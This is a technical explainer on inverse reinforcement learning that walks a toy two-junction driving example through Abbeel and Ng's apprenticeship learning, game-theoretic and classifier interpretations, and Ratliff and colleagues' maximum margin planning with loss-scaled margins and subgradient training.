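A different start gives a different result. From the trip that takes both roads, the first weights are (2, 1), on the lower edge of the consistent set, where the demonstrated road ties with road A. If the planner breaks the tie in favor of the demonstrated road, it has found the demonstrated trip, and the loop stops with (2, 1) as its last nonzero weights. If the planner picks road A, the search goes on, and another tie comes up at the second junction:

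| First trip | How the planner breaks ties | Last nonzero weights | A comfort point in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road A only, or road B only | No ties | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.33 |
| Both roads | For the demonstration | (2, 1) | 0.5 |
| Both roads | Against it, then for it | (0.5, 1.5) | 3 |
| Both roads | Against it twice | (1, 1) | 1 |

Every run ends with the demonstrated trip and a distance of zero, so every run succeeds by Abbeel and Ng's standard. But the final weights make a comfort point worth anywhere from 0.5 to 3 minutes, the whole range consistent with the demonstration, while the driver values it at 0.6 minutes.

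In the last row, the max-margin version would have ended at (0.6, 0.8). The projection method doesn't reach this point because 40 percent of its mix is still on the trip with both roads, which the learner no longer needs once it has found the other two trips. Zahavy and colleagues proposed "away steps" to remove such leftovers. In each round, the algorithm can reduce the share of a bad earlier policy instead of adding a new one.

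### Why the margin falls to zero

In the example, t reached zero because the learner found the demonstrated trip. More generally, if the learner could follow the demonstrator's policy, μ_E belongs to the hull of all policies, so its distance to that hull is zero.

A comparison set that contains every policy includes the demonstrator's own. The gap between that policy and itself is zero under any weights, so the smallest gap is never positive. All weights that fit the demonstration achieve this maximum of zero, as does w = 0, so maximizing the smallest gap over all policies can't distinguish among them.

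The raw maximum-margin answer for the driver depends on leaving the demonstrated trip out of the set of alternatives. Under the weights (0.6, 0.8), the demonstrated trip scores higher than the three alternative trips by 1, 1 and 2, and no other weights of length 1 give as large a smallest gap. If the demonstrated trip is included, the smallest gap is zero for every weight vector in the 45-degree wedge. Excluding it but allowing mixtures doesn't fix this, because a mixture that takes road A once in a thousand trips and otherwise matches the driver scores lower by only a thousandth of road A's full gap.

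A positive margin in Abbeel and Ng's loop therefore means that the search is incomplete. The weights point from what the learner can already do toward what the demonstrator does. They show where the learner still falls short and give the search a direction, but they are not a final best guess at the reward. Abbeel and Ng write that their theory makes "no guarantee about any set of weights w found".

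Sampling error can keep the margin above zero, but this doesn't make the final weights more informative. Suppose chance variation in traffic puts the estimate of μ_E at (0.1, 0.1), a little better than the true value on both features. No mixture of the four trips reaches that point. The nearest is the demonstrated trip, 0.14 away. The learner has found the right trip, but its final weights point from that trip toward the estimate, in the direction (1, 1), which is the direction of the sampling error.

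Sometimes no reward reproduces the answer by itself. A driver who tosses a coin at the first junction and takes road A half the time is optimal only if the two roads tie, so the weights must be a multiple of (2, 1). An ordinary planner given those weights will take the same road every time. More generally, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that for some convex objectives, no fixed reward has the solutions as its optimal policies. Their algorithm returns the average of the policies it found instead of the policy for the last reward.

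Some applications need a single reward anyway. In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári (2008) used the projection method to learn scores for grammar rules, with hand-parsed newspaper sentences as the demonstrations. A parser should return the same parse for a sentence every time, so they dropped the mixing step and kept the weights that did best on a validation set. The projection method did significantly worse than maximum margin planning and two other methods that fit their weights to an explicit objective. This is what one would expect if the method's intermediate weights are poor substitutes for its mixture, but the result comes from one task and doesn't isolate the cause.

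### An opponent and a classifier

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, describe the problem as a game between two players. The apprentice chooses a policy or a mixture ψ, and the environment chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst next to the expert. The apprentice's best guaranteed result is

v = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

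By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v is the same whichever player moves first. If the environment may choose any weights of length at most 1, its best reply to a mixture ψ is the unit vector pointing from μ(ψ) toward μ_E, and the apprentice loses by the distance between them. Minimizing that distance is Abbeel and Ng's problem. The weights in it are chosen to maximize the apprentice's loss, so they need not match what the demonstrator actually wanted.

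The game also shows a limitation of matching feature expectations. Syed and Schapire note that a policy guaranteed to do almost as well as the expert on any reward can't do much better than the expert either. Suppose a second driver takes both road A and road B, and ends up two minutes later and one comfort point worse off than the first driver. Abbeel and Ng's learner would copy this trip, because their limit on w allows weights that reward delay and discomfort.

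Syed and Schapire instead require the weights to be nonnegative and to sum to 1, which amounts to assuming that both features are good. The learner can then take the first driver's trip and gain at least 1 under any allowed weights. Replacing that trip one time in four with the trip that takes only road B raises the guaranteed gain to 1.25. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still sets up inverse reinforcement learning as this game against a worst-case reward.

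In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the support vector machine as a classifier that distinguishes the human demonstrator from every strategy the learner has found so far. The planner then searches for a policy that the classifier would label as human. Because the weights are supposed to converge on a standard for successful, human-like performance, he considers both "reward function" and "classifier" reasonable names for them.

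In Christiano's example of what can go wrong, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot learn to do. Collecting stars is then the surest sign of a human player, so the classifier may rely on it. An agent trained on this reward will try to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. Abbeel and Ng rule out this problem by assuming a planner that can optimize any linear reward as well as the human can. Without this assumption, the largest weights may go to whatever the learner is worst at, even if the human cares little about it.

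Later methods kept the classifier and replaced the linear weights with a neural network. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, as a game between a policy and a discriminator. In 2018, Fu and colleagues had to add structure to the discriminator to get a reward that would also be useful in other environments.

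### Bounds on rounds and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that both algorithms stop. With k features, each between 0 and 1, the number of rounds is at most of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

The proof shows that as long as the distance exceeds ε, each round multiplies it by a factor of at most √(k / (k + (1 − γ)²ε²)). To come within ε of the demonstrator's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe m demonstrated trajectories, where

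m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

With 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95 percent confidence, the second formula gives a bound of about 19,000 trajectories. For the same values, the shrinking factor guarantees that the algorithm stops within about 11,000 rounds. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment used 15 features, 30 rounds and a single two-minute demonstration, so the bounds are very conservative.

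Later work used the link to Frank and Wolfe's method to remove the logarithm from the bound on rounds. With away steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), although the constant depends on the shape of the hull and can be large. Zahavy and colleagues found that the version with away steps approached the demonstrator clearly faster than the version without them on both a five-by-five grid and a driving simulator. The number of rounds in Syed and Schapire's algorithm grows with log k instead of k·log k.

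All of these guarantees concern value, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on the units of the features. Neu and Szepesvári's *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) gives an example in which a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, but rescaling the features makes its value arbitrarily poor relative to the expert's. A small distance is good evidence that the policy performs well only if a unit of each feature matters about as much to the demonstrator as the learner's scale implies.

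### The gridworld and driving experiments

Abbeel and Ng compared their two algorithms on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. About one region in ten had a positive reward, and 30 percent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. With μ_E known exactly, both algorithms reduced the distance to the demonstrator at similar rates over 30 rounds, averaged across 40 runs, though the projection method did slightly better.

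Zahavy and colleagues showed in 2021 that the max-margin version is a "fully corrective" form of the Frank-Wolfe method. In every round it finds the best mixture of all earlier policies, so from the same starting set it can't do worse in that round than the projection version, which takes a step along one line. They conclude that the max-margin version has the better theoretical rate and add that Abbeel and Ng observed this in practice, but the 2004 paper reports the opposite. Neu and Szepesvári tried both on ten-by-ten grids and found that the projection version took less computation but was less reliable and needed more data. Which version is better probably depends on the problem and on how exact the planner is.

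A second gridworld test varied the number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three simpler ones that copy actions directly, either cell by cell or region by region. Their method needed only a few trajectories to approach the demonstrator's performance, while the others needed far more or never came close. The score was the value, under the true reward, of the best policy in the returned set. A user who doesn't know the true reward would have to pick that policy some other way. Abbeel and Ng knew the true weights in these tests but measured distance and value, and did not report how close the recovered weights were to the true ones.

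The driving experiment does report weights. One of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a three-lane highway where every other car was slower. Five features record the car's position (one of the lanes, or off the road on either side), and ten record the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. After 30 rounds, the authors chose a policy by inspection. In every style, the learned driving looked like the demonstration. The weights behind the chosen policies, for six of the features, were:

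| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
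| Right lane nasty: drive off-road, return to hit cars | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, and many do. Collisions have a negative weight in the two nice styles and a positive one in the two nasty styles. Other weights are harder to read as preferences. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left lane, but the two lanes' weights are almost equal. The last driver stayed in the middle lane throughout and showed no preference between the other two, yet the right lane has nearly twice the penalty of the left.

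The formula for the weights accounts for this. In each row, the five position weights sum to zero, apart from rounding. This must happen if each weight is proportional to the demonstrator's share of time in a position minus the learner's share, because both sets of shares sum to 1. If the weights are plain differences, as in the projection method, we can calculate the learner's earlier behavior from the last row. Its mixture spent about 19 percent of the time in the middle lane, 28 percent in the left lane and 51 percent in the right lane. The right lane has a larger penalty than the left because the learner had used it more. The weight on collisions is slightly positive because the demonstrator, who was ignoring the other cars, hit them 6 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for the learner's mixture.

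Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from a random policy, so if the weights depend on the learner's earlier policies, they should change from run to run. Castro, Li and Zhang observed this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) when they ran the algorithm on a 16-by-16 grid with a separate feature for every cell, so the weights were the reward itself. The recovered reward varied much more than that from their own method, which also uses demonstrations by worse performers. They attribute the variation to the random first policy and call the weights "unreliable", even though the algorithm is guaranteed to come close to the expert's feature expectations.

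## Maximum margin planning

Abbeel and Ng's weights are by-products of a search for a good policy in one environment. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted weights that would also work in places where nobody had given a demonstration. They applied their method to outdoor mobile robots, in which a perception system describes each patch of ground by features such as slope and vegetation, and a planner finds the lowest-cost path across a map. Engineers often converted features into costs with hand-designed rules, which they checked by watching the robot drive. Ratliff and colleagues instead learned the conversion from example paths. A cost is a negative reward, so the earlier notation still applies.

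### Many maps and one weight vector

The training set is a collection of maps, each with its own features, transition probabilities, start, goal and example path. The maps share only the weights, so a planner can learn to follow roads in one satellite image from a path that someone draws along a road in another.

Ratliff and colleagues treat learning from demonstrations as structured prediction, the branch of machine learning in which the output has many linked parts, such as the parse tree of a sentence. The input is a map and the output is a whole path. A learner that predicted each step separately might return steps that never reach the goal. A planner returns only complete paths, so the learner only has to find weights that make the planner's path resemble the demonstrated one.

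A loss measures how much a policy differs from the teacher's example. Each state-action pair on map i has a nonnegative number, and the loss L_i(π) of a policy π is the expected total of these numbers along its route. For path planning, a natural loss is the number of states that the planner visits and the teacher did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing this count, so that paths close to the example have a small loss.

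The margin then grows with the loss. Writing μ_i for the feature expectations of the example on map i, and μ_i(π) for those of another policy on the same map, they require

w·μ_i ≥ w·μ_i(π) + L_i(π) for every map i and every policy π

This solves a problem with Abbeel and Ng's margin when the comparison set contains every policy. The demonstrated policy has zero loss, so its required margin over itself is zero. A mixture that takes road A once in a thousand trips has a thousandth of road A's loss, so the demonstration needs only a thousandth of the margin over it that it needs over road A.

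For the driver, let the loss be 1 for each road taken that the driver passed up. The three alternative trips give

−w1 + 2·w2 ≥ 1

3·w1 − w2 ≥ 1

2·w1 + w2 ≥ 2

The third inequality is the sum of the other two, as before. The shortest weight vector that satisfies all three is (0.6, 0.8), which also maximizes the smallest gap over the three alternative trips. A different loss could lead to different weights.

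### The quadratic program and its compact form

Real examples rarely satisfy every inequality, so the full program gives each map a slack variable ζ_i, an allowance by which the example may fall short:

minimize ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ_i β_i ζ_i^q

subject to w·μ_i + ζ_i ≥ w·μ_i(π) + L_i(π) for every map i and every policy π

There are n maps. C sets how heavily slack is penalized, β_i corrects for differences in example length, and q is 1 to penalize the slack itself or 2 to penalize its square. As in the earlier programs with a fixed required gap, minimizing the length of w replaces a limit on its size.

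As written, the program has an inequality for every policy on every map. Only the policy with the largest right-hand side matters, and finding it is an ordinary planning problem in which the reward of each state-action pair is w·φ_i(s,a) + l_i(s,a), where l_i(s,a) is the pair's loss. Like any planning problem of this kind, it can be written as a linear program over how often a policy visits each pair. The dual of that program has one variable v_i(s) per state, and Ratliff and colleagues substitute it into the constraint:

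v_i(s) ≥ w·φ_i(s,a) + l_i(s,a) + Σ_s' p_i(s'|s,a)·v_i(s') for every state s and action a

w·μ_i + ζ_i ≥ Σ_s p_i(s)·v_i(s)

Here p_i(s'|s,a) is the probability of moving to s', with any discounting included, and p_i(s) is the probability of starting in s. Any numbers v_i that satisfy the first line are at least as large as the best achievable value from each state. If the example's value plus its slack is at least the expected v_i over starting states, that sum also beats every policy's value by at least the required margin. The two formulations are equivalent because, by duality, the lowest permitted v_i equals the best achievable value. A map with 100 states and four actions needs 401 inequalities instead of one for each of its 4^100 deterministic policies.

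The driver's version is small enough to write out. If we measure rewards relative to the demonstrated roads, with v1 and v2 for the two junctions, it reads

v2 ≥ 0 and v2 ≥ 1 − (3·w1 − w2)

v1 ≥ v2 and v1 ≥ 1 − (−w1 + 2·w2) + v2

ζ ≥ v1

At (0.6, 0.8) both gaps equal 1, so v1, v2 and ζ can all be zero.

### The hinge objective and its subgradient

Even the compact program is at least as hard to solve as the linear program for a single planning problem. Specialized planners are often much faster, such as A*, a search algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining cost to find lowest-cost paths. To use such planners, Ratliff and colleagues eliminate the constraints.

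At the optimum, each slack variable exactly equals the worst shortfall on its map, because any more slack would raise the objective for nothing. It can't be negative either. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, a later extension of the method, point out that the example is itself one of the policies in the comparison, and its shortfall against itself is zero. Replacing ζ_i with the shortfall, and dividing through by C, gives

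c(w) = (1/n) Σ_i β_i·[ max_π ( w·μ_i(π) + L_i(π) ) − w·μ_i ]^q + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where λ = 1/C. This is a hinge objective, so called because in the simplest case its graph is flat where the margin is satisfied and slopes upward where it isn't.

If the bracket is small, so is the loss of π̂, the policy that the planner would choose under w without the added loss. The value w·μ_i(π̂) is at least w·μ_i, so the bracket is at least L_i(π̂). The loss jumps whenever a change in w makes the planner switch paths, so it is hard to minimize directly. The hinge objective has no jumps, and it is convex because a maximum of linear functions is convex.

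It does have kinks, at weights where two policies tie for the maximum, and it has no gradient there. The subgradient method needs only a subgradient, which is the slope of a plane that touches the graph at the current point and nowhere rises above it. To get one, we find a policy π_i* that attains the maximum and differentiate as if it were fixed. With q = 1 and every β_i = 1, the result is

g = (1/n) Σ_i [ μ_i(π_i*) − μ_i ] + λw

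With q = 2, each difference is also multiplied by twice the shortfall, so badly violated examples have more influence.

### The training loop

Training starts from w = 0 and repeats these steps:

1. For every map, compute the reward of each state-action pair under w and add the pair's loss. On a cost map, this means subtracting the loss from the cost.
2. Run the planner on the modified map to get π_i*.
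3. Compute the feature expectations of π_i* and compare them with the example's.
4. Move the weights a short step of size α against the subgradient, w ← w − αg.

The last step raises the weight of any feature that the example has more of than the planned path, lowers the weight of any it has less of, and shrinks the whole weight vector slightly. As in Abbeel and Ng's loop, the learner compares the demonstrator with its own behavior, but here that behavior comes from the best policy for the current weights with the loss added, rather than from a mixture of all earlier policies.

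A* requires positive costs. If all features are nonnegative, the learner can prevent negative costs by setting any weight with the wrong sign to zero after each update. Designers can impose other constraints in the same step, such as requiring one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another.

For the driver, let λ = 1 and let the step size be 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on:

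| Round | Weights | Gap at the first junction | Gap at the second junction | Best trip with the loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Road A, then road B |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 0 | 5 | Road A, then the demonstrated road |
| 3 | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0 | The demonstrated road, then road B |
| 4 | (1.33, 0.67) | 0 | 3.33 | Road A, then the demonstrated road |
| 5 | (0.75, 1) | 1.25 | 1.25 | The demonstrated trip |
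| 6 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | All four trips tie |

In round 1 every trip has zero reward. Without the loss, the planner might return the demonstrated trip and leave the weights at zero. The loss breaks the tie in favor of the worst trip, so the weights start to change. By round 3 both of the driver's roads are at least tied for best, but the planner still takes road B because of its bonus of 1.

Adding the loss makes the condition for choosing a road stricter in training than in use. During training, every road the driver passed up has a bonus of 1, so the planner chooses the demonstrated road only if its gap exceeds 1. When the robot is in use, there is no example and so no bonus, and any positive gap is enough. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell compare the added loss to a handicap. In the 2006 experiments, paths planned with the loss added were generally worse than those planned on the final map,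 as expected.

In round 5 the demonstrated trip wins despite the handicap, so the two sets of features cancel and the weights only shrink. They reach (0.6, 0.8) in round 6. If the planner then returns the demonstrated trip again, the weights shrink too far, both gaps fall below 1, and the next few rounds bring them back. Later deviations shrink as the steps get smaller.

### Convergence and online regret

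The term (λ/2)‖w‖² makes the objective strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as a fixed parabola, and so has a single minimizer ŵ. With a constant step size α of at most 1/λ, and subgradients no longer than G in the region around ŵ, Ratliff and colleagues show that the weights after t rounds satisfy

‖w_t − ŵ‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)^t·‖w_0 − ŵ‖² + αG²/λ

If αλ = 0.1, the first term halves about every seven rounds. The second term doesn't shrink, so the weights approach a region around ŵ but may not reach ŵ. Steps proportional to 1/t, like those in the table, lead to the minimizer, but more slowly. The objective doesn't have to fall in every round with either kind of step.

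They also analyze an online setting in which maps arrive one at a time. The learner plans a path on each new map, then sees the correct path, pays the loss and updates its weights. Suppose that the features in each state have length at most 1, and that some weight vector u satisfies every margin constraint on every map without slack. If the learner knows the number of maps n and the length of u in advance, and sets λ accordingly, its total loss is at most of order

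‖u‖·√( n·(1 + ln n) )

The average loss per map therefore goes to zero. For ‖u‖ = 1, the bound on this average is, up to a constant factor, 0.24 after 100 maps and 0.03 after 10,000. A shorter u means a wider margin, so problems with a wide margin are easier to learn. The guarantee depends on a margin that grows with the loss. Requiring the same margin for every wrong path would give a much weaker bound that worsens as the map grows.

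The existence of u is a strong assumption, since one clear mistake by the teacher can rule it out. *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) removes this assumption. For any weights u, the total loss is then at most the earlier bound plus u's total shortfall on the same examples, so the bound is loose if no weights fit well. The paper also bounds the expected loss on a new example, provided that the examples are independent draws from the same source and that the learner uses the average of its weights over all rounds.

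These results all concern either the distance to ŵ, which minimizes the training objective, or the loss of the planned paths. None bounds the distance to the intended weights.

### Satellite images and laser scans

In the 2006 experiments, Ratliff and colleagues used A* to plan on grid maps where the robot could move from a cell to any of its eight neighbors. They used squared slack and corrected for the length of each example.

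The first experiment used a color satellite image. The features were five color classes and smoothed copies of them, which represented what was nearby. One training path followed a road, and another in the same region left the road and stayed among trees. The planner was trained on one path at a time and tested in a separate part of the image. It followed roads after training on the first path and stayed among trees after training on the second. The same features thus supported two quite different behaviors, though the results were shown only in pictures, without a score.

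The second experiment used laser range finder (ladar) scans of the area taken from a helicopter. The features included the mean and spread of elevation, reflectance and color, and measures of local shape. On regions held out from training, the learned paths often matched the teacher's. Where they differed, they still avoided buildings and grass and kept to roads.

Ratliff and colleagues compared this with two other ways of learning from a teacher. One was a classifier that predicted the next cell from local features, plus the distance and direction to the goal. It typically predicted 70 to 85 percent of steps correctly, but its paths were poor. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85 percent accuracy would get 20 steps in a row right only 4 percent of the time.

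In the other comparison, a trainer marked regions of low, medium and high cost, and a regression learned costs from these labels. The trainer understood the planner, could revise the labels after seeing the results, and had already seen maximum margin planning's cost maps for the same data. The regression's cost maps looked right, but its paths had a clearly higher loss on the held-out regions. People can apparently recognize a good path more easily than they can assign costs that produce one.

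The teacher in both experiments supplied paths, so there were no known true weights w* to compare with the learned w, unlike in Ng and Russell's grids. Ratliff and colleagues did not regard this as a gap. They aimed to reproduce behavior, and they call the method "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function" (an MDP is a Markov decision process). The experiments are good evidence that a loss-augmented margin can produce useful cost maps from very few examples, but they don't show whether the costs match what the teacher cared about.

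### Imperfect demonstrations

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) argues that the method has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behavior both optimal and significantly better than every alternative. According to the paper, this happens quite often, because either the demonstrator is imperfect or the planner's model omits something the demonstrator took into account.

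Adding slack is the standard way to handle a suboptimal expert. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives slack as an advantage of maximum margin planning over Abbeel and Ng's program, which may return only zero weights in that case. With slack, the maximum margin planning program always has a solution, usually a nonzero one.

Slack is most useful for mistakes like the one in the linear-programming example, where the driver took a road at a third junction that was half a minute slower and 0.2 points less comfortable than the alternative. With λ = 1 and a loss of 1 for the road passed up, the program still returns the weights (0.6, 0.8), with a shortfall of 1.46 at the third junction and a gap of 1 at the other two.

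But the program adds up shortfalls, so repeated mistakes can outweigh good choices. If the trip contained four junctions like the third one, the weights would be (0, 0.2), so time would not count. A car that followed these weights would wrongly take road B at the second junction, where the driver had chosen correctly.

Indifference causes a different problem. Suppose the driver finds the two roads equally good and makes two trips, taking road A on one and the more comfortable road on the other. As with the coin-tossing driver, only multiples of (2, 1) fit, and under them neither road beats the other by 1, so both trips need slack. The two shortfalls at the first junction have the same total for any gap between −1 and 1, so within that range the junction doesn't affect the answer. The program therefore returns the shortest weights that give a gap of 1 at the second junction. These are (0.3,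 −0.1), which penalize comfort and make the car take road A every time.

Ziebart and colleagues instead fit a model in which a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Under this model, an even split between the two roads implies equal rewards. In their own test on taxi drivers, the model predicted routes better than maximum margin planning did. Their objection holds even though the 2006 program included slack, because the answer that slack provides can misrepresent a demonstrator who is indifferent or often wrong.

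Slack also has a drawback when the driver makes no mistakes, because the user has to choose λ. For λ up to 5/3, the program returns (0.6, 0.8) for the original two junctions, the same weights as without slack. Above 5/3, it returns shorter weights that leave a smaller gap at the first junction. From λ = 5 on, the weights are multiples of (2, 1) and the demonstrated road only ties with road A. The demonstration does not determine λ, so in practice users choose it by checking the loss on held-out examples.

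On real terrain, the most common flaw in an example path is that it is slightly too long. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell describe an example that swings wide around some obstacles through uniform grass. The planner requires the cost of grass to be positive, so a path that cuts the corner always has a lower total cost, and no weights make the example optimal. Because the example crosses more grass than the shorter path, every update lowers the cost of grass. Eventually that cost is so low that the planner also crosses grass on maps where the teacher had gone around it.

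They propose normalizing the feature counts of both paths before comparing them, so that paths of different lengths over identical terrain have equal counts. They also propose replacing the example with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around it, to ignore small wobbles in the teacher's drawing. Both changes improved performance on held-out paths, though the corridor helped only when it was not too wide. The corridor also makes the objective nonconvex, so training can end in a local minimum, but they report that these minima were satisfactory with more than a few examples.

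### Later forms

The 2006 method still needed someone to supply good features. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) introduced MMPBoost, which trains simple classifiers or regressions during learning and adds them as new features. *Learning to Search* replaced it with a simpler family of algorithms called LEARCH. In each round, LEARCH labels the ground along the loss-augmented path +1 and the ground along the example path −1, fits a regression to these labels, and adds the result to the log of the cost. Taking the exponential keeps every cost positive and lets costs span a much wider range than a weighted sum of the same features would.

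LEARCH produced cost maps for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle that drove more than 600 kilometers with them in monitored field tests. At one site of about 60 square kilometers, the learned map had an average loss of 0.551 on held-out paths, compared with 0.675 for a map that engineers had tuned by hand. In two comparisons on the same courses, Crusher drove slightly farther with the learned maps but incurred 23 and 15 percent less cost. These cost estimates came from the vehicle's onboard perception system, which engineers had also tuned by hand, so they measure agreement with a more detailed set of judgments rather than true risk.

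Self-driving research adopted the hinge objective but changed much of the rest of the method. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) uses it to learn the weights of a planner's separate costs, along with a second objective that penalizes distance from the human trajectory. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021) has a neural network produce the costs, and compares the human trajectory with randomly sampled ones instead of all possible paths. Sampling makes training practical without an exact planner, but a bad trajectory that is never sampled contributes nothing to the training loss.

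Some of these planners also changed the loss. *Differentiable Raycasting for Self-supervised Occupancy Forecasting* (2022) notes that two trajectories equally far from the human's may deserve different costs if one of them hits an obstacle. The planner in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) requires a larger margin over trajectories that collide or leave the road. It samples 512 trajectories that the car could physically follow and averages the 32 largest margin violations, whereas the 2006 method uses only the largest. On the nuScenes driving dataset, its planned paths collided 0.07 percent of the time on average, against 0.71 percent for ST-P3, an earlier planner that also learns costs. The two planners differ in much more than the margin, so the improvement can't be attributed to the loss alone.

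The objective is also used outside robotics. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues derived a similar one in their work on inverse optimization. Their "augmented suboptimality loss" handles decisions that no single cost vector explains, and in special cases it coincides with the structured support vector machine on which maximum margin planning is based. *Learning-Based Hierarchical Approach for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) uses this loss to learn a linear objective under which a known good solution becomes optimal.

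Recent work on the original task, off-road navigation from overhead data, still learns costs from driven paths but can use other training methods. Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Trailblazer*, learn cost maps through a differentiable version of A*. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) fits the likelihood of driven paths, using 1,130 kilometers of GPS tracks. In field tests, its long-range planner produced routes within 5.5 percent of the distance a human driver covered, compared with 13.9 percent for a short-range planner.

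## How the loss function changes the chosen weights

Maximum margin planning requires a larger gap over policies with a larger loss, but the demonstration doesn't determine those losses, so someone has to choose them. So far, both roads the driver passed up have had a loss of 1, and the program has returned the weights (0.6, 0.8). Changing these losses changes the weights the program returns for the same demonstration.

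### Gap per unit of loss

The idea of scaling the margin comes from work on reading handwriting. Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, in *Max-Margin Markov Networks* (2003), predicted whole words averaging about eight letters, and a wrong answer could have one wrong letter or eight. They therefore required a gap proportional to the number of wrong letters. With policies in place of words, their problem is

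maximize t

subject to w·(μ_E − μ(π)) ≥ t·L(π) for every policy π, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

This is Abbeel and Ng's program with t·L(π) in place of t. As before, dividing the weights by a positive t turns it into a search for the shortest weights that meet a fixed requirement, here a gap of at least L(π). That is maximum margin planning without slack, so the direction of its weights maximizes the smallest value of

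w·(μ_E − μ(π)) / L(π)

over all policies with a positive loss. For the driver, (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and a gap of 1 per unit of loss, and no other weights of length 1 do as well.

The ratio remains meaningful for policies close to the demonstration, because a mixture that rarely takes road A has the same ratio as road A. The ratio of any other mixture lies between the ratios of its parts, so mixtures add no new conditions. If the required gap were fixed at 1, a mixture that takes road A once in a thousand trips would require weights a thousand times as long, and no finite weights would be long enough for every mixture.

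Even without mixtures, a fixed gap can distort the chosen weights when a junction is rarely reached. If the driver reaches the second junction on only one trip in a hundred, switching to road B there lowers the policy's value by (3·w1 − w2)/100, so requiring a gap of 1 between policies means 3·w1 − w2 ≥ 100. The shortest weights that satisfy this and the condition at the first junction are (40.2, 20.6). Under these weights, a comfort point is worth 0.51 minutes, close to the value at which the demonstrated road ties with road A. If the required gap is instead the expected loss, with a loss of 1 per wrong road, the gap for this switch also falls to a hundredth, and the chosen weights are still (0.6, 0.8).

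### From policy gaps to action gaps

The last example works because the policy gap is a weighted sum of action gaps. To show this in general, let v(s) be the value of following the demonstrated policy from state s, with any discounting included in the transition probabilities as before. The action gap for action a in state s is

G(s,a) = v(s) − w·φ(s,a) − Σ_s' p(s'|s,a)·v(s')

Let ρ(s,a) be the expected number of times that an alternative policy π takes action a in state s. These frequencies satisfy the flow constraints that Ratliff and colleagues use in their program. The visits to each state equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere:

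Σ_a ρ(s',a) = p(s') + Σ_s,a ρ(s,a)·p(s'|s,a)

Multiplying both sides by v(s'), summing over s' and rearranging gives

Σ_s p(s)·v(s) = Σ_s,a ρ(s,a)·[ v(s) − Σ_s' p(s'|s,a)·v(s') ]

The left side is the value of the demonstrated policy from the start. The value of π is Σ_s,a ρ(s,a)·w·φ(s,a), and subtracting it from both sides leaves

policy gap = Σ_s,a ρ(s,a)·G(s,a)

The sum uses the alternative policy's visit frequencies and the demonstrated policy's action gaps. For the trip that takes both road A and road B, the sum under the intended weights is 0.2 + 2.4 = 2.6, as in the first table.

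The loss of π is also a sum over visits, Σ_s,a ρ(s,a)·l(s,a), so the margin constraint becomes

Σ_s,a ρ(s,a)·[ G(s,a) − l(s,a) ] ≥ 0 for every policy π

Suppose the loss is 1 whenever a policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator's. If a policy departs from the demonstration in only one state, and the demonstrator reaches that state, then the policy reaches it too, and every other term in its sum is zero. The constraint therefore requires an action gap of at least 1 in that state, however rarely the demonstrator visits it. If the demonstrator reaches every state, the program requires a gap of at least 1 for every alternative action in every state. Komanduru and Honorio use the same constraint, up to the factor γ, but minimize the sum of absolute values instead of the Euclidean length.

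The requirement is weaker in states that the demonstrator never reaches. Suppose the driver never takes road A, which leads to a side junction where the demonstrated policy still specifies a choice. A policy that takes road A and then makes the other choice at the junction disagrees with the demonstrated policy twice, so its two action gaps must add up to at least 2. If road A has an action gap of 3, the gap at the side junction can be as low as −1, so the weights may favor the other choice there.

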